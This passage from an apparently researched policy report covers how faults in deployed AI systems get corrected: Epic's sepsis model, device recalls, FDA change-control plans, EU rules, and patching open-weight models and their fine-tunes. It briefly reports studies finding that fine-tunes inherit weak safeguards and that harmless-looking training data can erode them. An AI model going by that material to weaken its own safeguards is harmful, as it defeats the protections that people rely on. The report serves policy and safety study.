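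The best-documented correction of this kind involves a sepsis-warning model much simpler than a chatbot. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, developed the model and offers it to its customers. Because Epic is both developer and vendor, the correction had one fewer company to pass through. Even so, about three years after Epic released an improved version, more of its customers were still using the original than the new one.

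### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone evaluated it independently.

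In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it. The model could therefore get credit for flagging a patient doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that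 matters to patients.

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures and its false-alarm rate imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss 44, and would also flag about 159 patients without sepsis. Doctors and nurses could not easily notice how often it was wrong, because they see alerts one patient at a time and a missed case produces no alert.

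A second Michigan study found a more basic fault. The model seemed accurate when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. But on data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

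Epic responded in 2021 that customers have to validate and tune the model before they use it (Tech Brew, 2021). MedCity News (2021) also described validation as the hospital's job, and noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never reviewed many of the prediction models in hospitals.

### The replacement and who adopted it

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, so that study can't have prompted the project. Customers received the new version in August 2022 according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), or in November according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

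The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression formula with the same coefficients in every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. The company also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard based on organ failure around the time of a suspected infection.

Epic has given researchers two counts of how many organisations use each version. Dutta and colleagues report the first, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the second in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

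| Date | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 125 organisations | 78 organisations |
| August 2025 | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations (731 hospitals) |

If all 17 organisations added to the second column had upgraded from the first version, the remaining 108 would take until about March 2027 to upgrade at the same pace, more than four years after the release. The actual date is likely to be later, because some of the 17 may have been new users and the last organisations to switch will probably be slower than the rest.

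The share of hospitals using the new version may be higher than the share of organisations that have switched to it. The 95 organisations that had switched averaged almost eight hospitals each, but Epic's figures don't include the number of hospitals still on the first version. If large hospital groups upgraded first, as large laboratories did with the kidney equation, most hospitals could already have the new version.

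Ignorance of the fault doesn't fully explain the delay. Michigan's own hospital switched to Epic's replacement in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their criticism and about two years after the replacement was released. Until then, according to Wong and colleagues, the hospital used the first version for live alerts.

### What a hospital has to do before switching

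A hospital that changes its sepsis model may have to train the new one, whereas a laboratory can change its kidney equation by replacing a few constants. Epic supplied the design, list of inputs and training settings for a new sepsis model to Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. Hospital staff matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. From March to August 2024, they ran the model and stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, before considering whether to use it for patients.

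The new version of the model performs better. Wong and colleagues compared it with the old version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the new version. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure, lowest to highest site | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

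The second version was the one sending live alerts, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert could lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 counts as signs of infection. But the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died. Even the better model raised 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

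The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic recommends 25 for a hospital's first evaluation. At Michigan, that threshold would have missed more than 40% of cases. At Emory, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms. A hospital also can't keep the threshold it used for the first version. If it has written the old score into its treatment protocols, as benefit programmes did with lung-function percentages, it has to revise the protocols too.

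It's less clear how much a hospital gains from retraining. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without retraining at three hospitals near Boston. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, well within the range at the four retrained sites. When they judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Retrained versions scored higher on similar tests, at 0.75 to 0.86, but those tests used different definitions, which may explain as much of the gap as retraining does.

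Researchers also disagree about muting alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the number that staff have to handle, and calculate that muting repeat alerts for eight hours would remove many of them. In the Tufts hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, simulated eight-hour muting reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm earlier, which muted the later, correct alert. Muting may still be necessary on a busy ward, but a hospital that uses it should test the model with muting switched on.

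Retraining also makes the next correction harder. Epic can change the design for everyone, but hospitals that trained their own versions now have different models under the same name, and each hospital would probably have to retrain and retest its own.

### Who knows of a fault and who pays to fix it

The table shows how work is usually divided when a hospital buys an AI product. For the sepsis model, Epic does the work in the first two rows.

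| | Can know about | Can change | Has to retest | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Faults in the model, but often not how a product uses it | The model and its retirement date | The new model | Developing the model |
| Product vendor | The product's design and the vendor's own test results | The product's design, inputs and suggested settings | The product with the new model in it | Developing the product, and sometimes grants to customers |
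| Hospital | Results for its own patients, if it checks | Local training, threshold, muting and whether to switch | The new version on its own patients | Staff time to train, test and install it |
| Clinician | Alerts for individual patients | The response to each alert | Nothing | Time spent on false alerts |

Epic could redesign the model, but each hospital held the patient outcome data that would show whether it worked there. A fault can therefore go unnoticed unless the hospital compares the model's scores with its patients' outcomes.

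More hospitals are checking their machine learning models for accuracy and bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. But only 58.1% reported any evaluation or monitoring after installation in 2024. Most of those had no continuous check for declining performance, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

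These figures are self-reported by hospitals and don't show how thorough the checks were or whether anyone repeated them after an update. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that well-resourced health systems test more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. A vendor that leaves validation to its customers is therefore also leaving it to the hospitals least able to do it.

The expense of installing a new tool may also discourage hospitals from switching. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres reported in interviews and questionnaires that sepsis tools were complex and resource-intensive to install. Getting clinicians to accept the tools was particularly difficult, and machine-learning tools met with more distrust than simple rules. Hospitals still using Epic's first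 version have already done this work once.

The news site STAT found that Epic had given some health systems up to $1 million in incentives to adopt its algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The programme began in 2017, so these payments may have helped spread Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders had tested it.

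The same programme could speed up corrections. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports that the programme's 2026 criteria included "staying current" and that one Louisiana health system received $755,000. The reported criteria don't mention the sepsis model. But extra payments seem to have raised hospitals' use of activated protein C, so a grant tied to replacing the model's first version might well work.

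### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A manufacturer can also correct a medical product through a recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the FDA's definition of a recall, which covers the "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. A company can therefore recall an AI product by issuing new software, without removing the product from the hospital.

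The definition of a recall excludes improvements to a product that complies with the law. Epic described its second sepsis model as an upgrade, and customers could keep using the first. A recall would have required a finding that something was wrong with the old version, a list of the affected customers, and a record of whether each had received the correction.

Two studies estimate that companies have recalled about 5% to 6% of AI medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903. Some devices had several recalls, so Lee and colleagues counted 182 in all, 109 of them for diagnostic or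 measurement errors.

Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls, of which 68 (42%) had software design as the recorded cause and another 37 were still under investigation by the companies. Chen and colleagues also say that software changes contributed substantially, but their table lists only seven recalls (4%) as caused by a changed software design or poor control of software changes. The study therefore provides little evidence that updates are a common source of faults, though some of the 37 open investigations could change that.

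In Ren and colleagues' data, the median recall came 458 days after the FDA authorised the device. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. These figures measure how long a product was on the market before its maker acted, but not how long the correction then took to reach hospitals.

The closest evidence on that is the number of recalls still open. When Lee and colleagues checked in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't prove that faulty copies are still in use, since the paperwork may lag behind the repairs, but three years is a long time for a software correction.

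Stand-alone software was recalled much less often than software combined with hardware (2.1% of devices compared with 12.1%). Hardware has more ways to fail, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But companies can also fix stand-alone software in routine updates that they don't call recalls, and Lee and colleagues note that they did not count such updates. A low recall rate may therefore mean that a product has few faults or that its maker fixes them without a recall.

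Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on patients before clearance, or having clearances lapse unless the company produces confirming data. The second option would resemble the condition that European regulators placed on activated protein C.

### Approving changes in advance

If the FDA had to review every significant change to an AI device before release, patients could wait months for a correction. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain changes before making them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* summarises the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, under which the plan has three parts:

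- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on new scans.
- **Modification protocol.** It specifies how it will make and test each change, and the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make one of the listed changes and release the new version without another submission if it passes the agreed tests. The plan doesn't cover a new medical use, unrestricted replacement of the model, or a model that keeps learning by itself.

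Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the manufacturer retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the old one, on patients whose data were not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

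These tests would catch a version that was worse overall or for a particular group. They could still miss negative flips, which a comparison of totals can hide. A plan could also set a limit on negative flips, since the manufacturer already runs both versions.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. Manufacturers of the other 140 can still make minor changes, but a significant change generally requires a new submission.

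A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's language model has a harder problem, because the provider may retire the model with 60 days' notice. A plan would have to describe the replacement model and its tests before that model existed, and it could not allow the unrestricted replacement that the guidance rules out. The manufacturer could specify a fixed set of cases that any replacement must pass, but the FDA might not accept this for a model the manufacturer did not train. Without a plan, the manufacturer might have to complete its own testing and an FDA review within those 60 days.

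A plan also shortens only the delay before an update is released. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, but most of the known delay came afterwards, while hospitals trained, tested and installed it.

### Duties to correct a faulty system

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to act immediately if they have reason to think a system breaks the Act's rules. They will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and the organisations using it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall applies to systems already in use and can consist of switching them off.

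This duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cobalt.

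Medical AI already falls under European device law, which requires manufacturers to publish safety notices when they take corrective action. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 separate notices about 39 of the 903 devices they studied.

A recall rule or Article 20 might not have forced Epic to replace its first sepsis model, because both apply only when a product breaks the rules. Singh accepted that Epic's figures were correct under its own definition of sepsis. The model performed poorly under a better definition, much as the 2006 kidney equation did once a more accurate one was available. The law is more useful when a product fails to meet its stated specification than when the specification is out of date.

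American rules on decision-support software have focused on disclosure. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required developers of certified records systems to tell customers how the predictive tools they supplied had been trained and tested, and how often they would update them. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements. Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the second sepsis model, as Dutta and colleagues note, but outside researchers don't have the same access.

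Disclosure would have helped with the first version, because a careful reader could have seen that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. But a hospital couldn't have learned from disclosure which threshold to use, or that the model would do worse there than elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, but a hospital would have needed local testing to find out how much worse.

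### Notice, audit and liability in contracts

Where the law doesn't require a vendor to announce a new version or report a known fault, a hospital depends on its contract with the vendor. These contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to say how many include either requirement.

Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider could use that agreement to obtain notice of known faults.

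Public bodies in Europe can also use model contract clauses for buying AI, published with the European Commission's support. The clauses provide for audits of the supplier but leave liability and payment for the parties to negotiate. A hospital that adopted them could examine a faulty product but would still have to negotiate who pays to retest the replacement.

The notice a vendor can give hospitals also depends on the notice it gets from its model supplier. A vendor that gets 60 days' notice before a model is withdrawn can't safely promise hospitals six months with each version, unless it has another way to keep the old model running. Even if it passes on all 60 days, a hospital that tests as Mass General Brigham did would have less than half the time needed for the silent run alone. The vendor could shorten the hospital's work by supplying test cases and its own comparison results, but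 the hospital would still need to check the product on its own patients.

Local training makes liability harder to assign. If a retrained sepsis model misses a patient, the vendor can blame the hospital's data or choice of threshold, and the hospital can blame the model's design. Unless their contract assigns responsibility for each part, a court may have to decide.

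## Correcting downloaded models and their fine-tunes

A hospital that buys an AI product has a contract with a company that can change it, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with anyone, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't guarantee that users will adopt it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. A hosting site can delete the original files, which stops many casual users from downloading them, but copies remain wherever people have stored or reposted them.

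The developer is therefore in much the same position as Boston Scientific, whose new factory settings left existing defibrillators almost unchanged. But people also fine-tune downloaded models into new ones, so the models in use include some that the original developer never made.

### One model and its 146 descendants

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used records of 1.86 million models there to draw their family trees. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations.

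Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children. Thirteen were quantised versions, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and five were fine-tunes. The other 128 descendants all came from two of the fine-tunes. If IBM found a fault and contacted the makers of all 18 children, it would still have to reach the makers of the other 128 models, which were 88% of all descendants.

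How hard it is to correct a descendant depends on how its maker produced it. Converting the corrected base into a new quantised version is fairly easy. A merged model, which combines the parameters of two or more models, needs merging again. A fine-tune may need retraining, which is usually the most work. In each case, someone must still be maintaining the model and be willing to correct it.

Other families are far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it also counts models on other sites. These derivatives are spread over more than 460 Qwen models, so a fault in one version would affect only some of them.

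Many people also start from a copy of a model republished by someone other than its developer. Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in quantised and ready-to-train forms, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. Its users get the original developer's correction only once Unsloth republishes the corrected model.

### How complete the ancestry records are

Hugging Face could warn the owner of every affected descendant if it knew which models those were. Owners can record a model's base in a tag, but they don't have to. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable tags on only 25.8%. Popular models had better records, but 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth still lacked this information. Some existing tags are also wrong because people copy them from other repositories.

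*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a similar result. Its sample had 35,101 parent-child pairs in the declared records and 141,669 after the study filled in missing links. If the added links are right, owners had declared only about a quarter of all pairs. The study also kept just one parent for each merged model, usually the one with the most downloads. That makes sense for counting family lines, but a warning system would need every parent.

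Some of the missing information is in the model card, the page that describes a model. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that searched the cards for model names found the right base for 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. All of those models had a known base, so the program would probably do worse on models whose owners recorded nothing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that about 60% of models had no card or an uninformative one. The informative cards often named the original base and not the immediate parent, which is enough to trace a fault in the base but not one that arose in an intermediate fine-tune.

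Warnings can get lost in the same way. Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's card was about half as long as its parent's, so a notice on the base model's card might well be missing from its descendants' cards. Licences also differed in about 15% of the parent-child pairs they examined, and the child's was often more permissive. A developer could make installing corrections a condition of the licence, but some descendants would probably have licences that omitted it.

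Comparing the models' weights would be more reliable. A fine-tune's weights usually stay close to those of its base, so the resemblance can show where a model came from even if its owner recorded nothing. Comparing every pair among millions of models would take too long. Lan and colleagues, who wanted to save storage space, instead made a small fingerprint of each part of a model and compared the fingerprints. Hugging Face could adapt this method to search for the descendants of a faulty model.

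It could also start with the models people download most. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. In March 2026, that would have been about 41,000 repositories, few enough for an automated search. The search would still miss private models, which may include many that companies use with customers.

### How long old models stay in use

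Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in May 2026, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 still had the most downloads of any model in its size class, at 152.4 million. Qwen2.5-7B was second with 133.8 million, more than twice as many as its successor, Qwen3-8B.

These cumulative totals favour older models, so recent activity is better evidence of persistence. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models in recent months, although Meta no longer updated or supported them. In February 2026, Llama models were also the base for 11% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked. So in the replacement model from the first section, d, the share of new units on the old default, was still above zero.

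Download counts are a poor guide to how much people use a model. An automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads a year. A company can serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once. Published totals also differ. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, but Lambert and Brand count 476 million for the whole Llama family from late 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their older data, which may explain part of the difference.

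Some users do switch models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models, Llama's share of open-model text fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most-used models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Researchers may also be changing models faster, judging by the title of *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026). That study defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, so a model past its lifespan can still have many users.

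An OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing the model's name in a request, much as with any other API. A company that has installed a model and trained it on its own data has far more to redo, and download counts are also most likely to miss this kind of user.

### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Researchers have measured little of what happens after a developer removes a model, but they have followed several withdrawn training datasets. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), DukeMTMC went offline in June 2019 after press coverage; it contained surveillance video that researchers had recorded on Duke University's campus and used without the consent of the people in it. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face images, the same month.

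Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied both datasets in 2021, along with a third called Tiny Images. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports their findings that all three were still widely available through file-sharing sites and as modified versions, and that published papers had used them hundreds of times after their withdrawal.

A group at Imperial College London made one modified version of MS-Celeb-1M by cleaning the images, and offered it as training data for a 2019 competition, along with models already trained on it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used this version after Microsoft had removed the original, and explained why. It studied how being in such datasets affects the people pictured, and needed a realistic system to test. So some people use withdrawn datasets knowingly and for a considered reason.

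The remaining users are hard to count. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a study that found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. The paper's own GitHub search found none, but it relied on the datasets' names, so it could easily have missed projects that used a renamed copy.

The withdrawals were also poorly explained. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a review of six well-known cases. Three of the owners, including Microsoft, gave no reason for removing the data. When the *Financial Times* asked, Microsoft said it had retired the website because the research challenge was over. Anyone with a copy could have read that answer and seen no reason to stop using the data.

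Models may not persist as strongly as these datasets did. Researchers often keep an old dataset to compare new results with earlier ones, while most model users want a model that works well and will switch to a better one if that's easy. But a withdrawn dataset also has lasting effects through the models people trained on it, and a faulty base model can have similar effects through its fine-tunes.

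### Whether a fault survives fine-tuning

Many fine-tunes consist of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the base model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one example in *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the adapter has 17.4 million parameters and the base has 1.7 billion. The base therefore keeps whatever it learned about a withdrawn formula. The adapter can change the answer, but there is little reason to expect it to unless its training examples cover that subject. A hospital that trained a model to write discharge letters would probably not have included examples of kidney equations.

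Direct evidence that fine-tuned models inherit flaws from their base model comes mainly from security research. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that they inherit weaknesses in its safeguards. It didn't test medical facts, but Paul and colleagues found that even training designed to erase a retracted claim often suppressed it only for particular wordings, so training on an unrelated task seems unlikely to remove it.

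A fine-tune can also be faulty when its base model is sound. According to *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), training data that looks harmless can weaken a model's safeguards. Owners who move to a corrected base still have to test their own versions.

### Passing on a correction as a weight difference

When a developer corrects a base model, the owner of a fine-tune could in principle add the same change to their own version:

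patched fine-tune = old fine-tune + (new base − old base)

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the old base model, 0.58 in the fine-tune and 0.47 in the new base model. The correction lowered it by 0.03, so the patched fine-tune gets 0.55. Repeating this for every parameter needs no training data and very little computation. The developer could publish the differences once for everyone to use.

Researchers usually do the same sum in a different order, adding the fine-tune's changes to the new base. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama 3.0 separately in three languages, then added each set of changes to Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a general knowledge test in each language.

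| Language | Fine-tune of Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 without changes | Llama 3.1 with the fine-tune's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The patched Turkish model did as well as the old fine-tune, and the Malagasy one did slightly better. In Sinhala, the new version of Llama was already better than the old fine-tune, so the fine-tune's owner would have done best to drop it.

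The method can also fail badly. Lin and colleagues treated five snapshots from the training of another model, OLMo 2, as successive versions and trained each one on mathematics. Before this maths training, the last snapshot scored 65.5% on a set of school maths problems. Adding the changes that the training had made to the previous snapshot raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from training the last snapshot directly. Adding the changes from the earliest snapshot instead cut the score to 19.6%.

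A parameter's effect depends on all the others, so a change that helps one version of a model can damage another if the rest of the model differs too much. Further training brought the damaged model up to 78.6%, but that training requires the data that the patch was supposed to make unnecessary. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports better transfers when researchers used a few labelled examples to filter out changes that didn't suit the new model. Most owners could probably supply those examples.

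Even modest updates to a model make old adapters less effective. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. An old adapter did worse on every updated version than on the original, but still better than no adapter.

Chen and colleagues tested a real update to Qwen3-4B that kept the model's structure but changed its weights. They had trained an adapter for each of 19 people to predict how that person would tag films. When the adapters were copied to the updated model, their accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and results got worse for 18 of the 19 people. Of the answers that had been right before the update, 23% became wrong, a change known as a negative flip. An owner who applied a patch like this to fix one fault could introduce many negative flips.

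The sum is often impossible between model generations because many of the old model's parameters have no counterpart in the new one. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 word pieces, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, most of them of a new type, and a vocabulary of about 248,000.

For such cases, Chen and colleagues built Heirloom, which trains a new adapter to imitate the old personalised model's answers. On the film task, its accuracy was within 1.7 points of full retraining, and the user didn't need to have kept the original tags. One such transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. The method preserves someone's preferences well, but it is a risky way to deliver a correction because, if the old model's answers reflect the fault, the new adapter will learn the fault too.

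These experiments all measured whether skills carried over, and none tested whether a patch removed a fault. The result could also depend on which two versions the developer compares. On a harder maths test, the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 50.3% and that of Llama 3.0 scored 28.8%, but the base models scored 19.3% and 17.3%. When Lin and colleagues added Llama 3.0's chat training to the newer base, the score was only 29.9%. Most of the improvement had come from the chat training Meta gave Llama 3.1, so the difference between the two base models barely included it. A developer that corrects a fault during chat training would need to publish the difference between the chat versions, and that patch would suit only fine-tunes that started from the chat model.

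### Fine-tunes hosted by a provider

A fine-tune that runs on the provider's computers stops working when the provider retires its base model. This limits how long an inherited fault can last, but the customer then has to train and test a replacement, and may no longer have the original examples. Collecting the old model's answers before the retirement date would help, but training the replacement on them could copy the fault.

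An adapter for the model that Apple builds into its devices also works with only one version of that model. According to Chen and colleagues, the model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. App developers can retrain their adapters on a server after each change. A personal adapter is harder to replace, because the user's private data should stay on the phone.

A provider could retrain its customers' adapters if it had kept their data. Xu and colleagues estimate that this takes about four hours per adapter on one high-end processor, or 8,000 hours for 2,000 adapters. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, retraining would cost $8 per adapter, or $16,000 in total. Checking that each adapter still worked would probably cost more.

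The researchers' own method, ReLoRA, starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the base, and reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested. In an early experiment on sorting texts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% when both parts had full weight and 77.2% after the researchers tuned the weights. A provider that applied one standard mix to every customer could therefore damage some customers' models.

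### Limiting a hazard before release

Developers can't take back published weights, so they have the most control just before publication. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API in October 2026. It promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day. Until the release, Moonshot could still have changed the model for everyone who used it.

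The company had also tried to make the model less useful to attackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than K3.

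Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's account of this work as unusually frank for a product launch. Without both scores, a statement that the company had reduced the model's hacking skills would have suggested a much safer model. Users can also train a downloaded model further, so the reduction may not last. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

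Filtering before release also works only for hazards the developer already knows about. A developer releasing a model in early 2021 could not have filtered out the race-based kidney equations on the grounds that they had been withdrawn, because the task force didn't withdraw its support for them until that September.

### What users can repair themselves

Open weights also let people correct a model without waiting for its developer. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists being able to inspect and modify a model, keep data private and control how it runs among the reasons for choosing an open model. The organisation campaigns for open software, but these are real advantages. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines, they didn't need Alibaba to issue an update. A hospital that found a race adjustment in a downloaded model could likewise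 train it on the 2021 kidney equation, check the results on its own cases and share the corrected version.

Users can also reject an update that makes their work worse. Because no provider can switch off the old version, they can keep it for as long as they need to test the new one.

Researchers also benefit from this permanence. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 34.3% of them included at least one model that the provider had shut down. Other scientists can't repeat those experiments unless the provider brings the model back, but they could still run a downloaded model years later.

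Repairing a model takes skill, though, and a small clinic that downloaded one because it was free may have nobody who can do it. Even a good repair would appear on Hugging Face as one more descendant of the faulty model, and other users would have to find it and decide whether to trust it.

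## Recall measures and how far they reach

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a released model may need to limit the harm long before it has a corrected version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what the developer can do in the meantime. Its plan is adapted from how computer security teams handle break-ins, and it distinguishes containment, which stops a fault from doing more harm, from remediation, which removes the cause. A provider might contain a fault within minutes by blocking certain requests, then spend months on the remedy.

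The plan assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. For open-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues consider the same restrictions "largely unenforceable".

### From limits to shutdown

The table lists their five groups of measures, with the preparation and the customer costs that follow from each.

| Measure | What the developer does | What it needs beforehand | Cost to customers |
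|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain people, or serves only an approved list | A way to identify users, and a list of critical customers | Anyone blocked loses the service |
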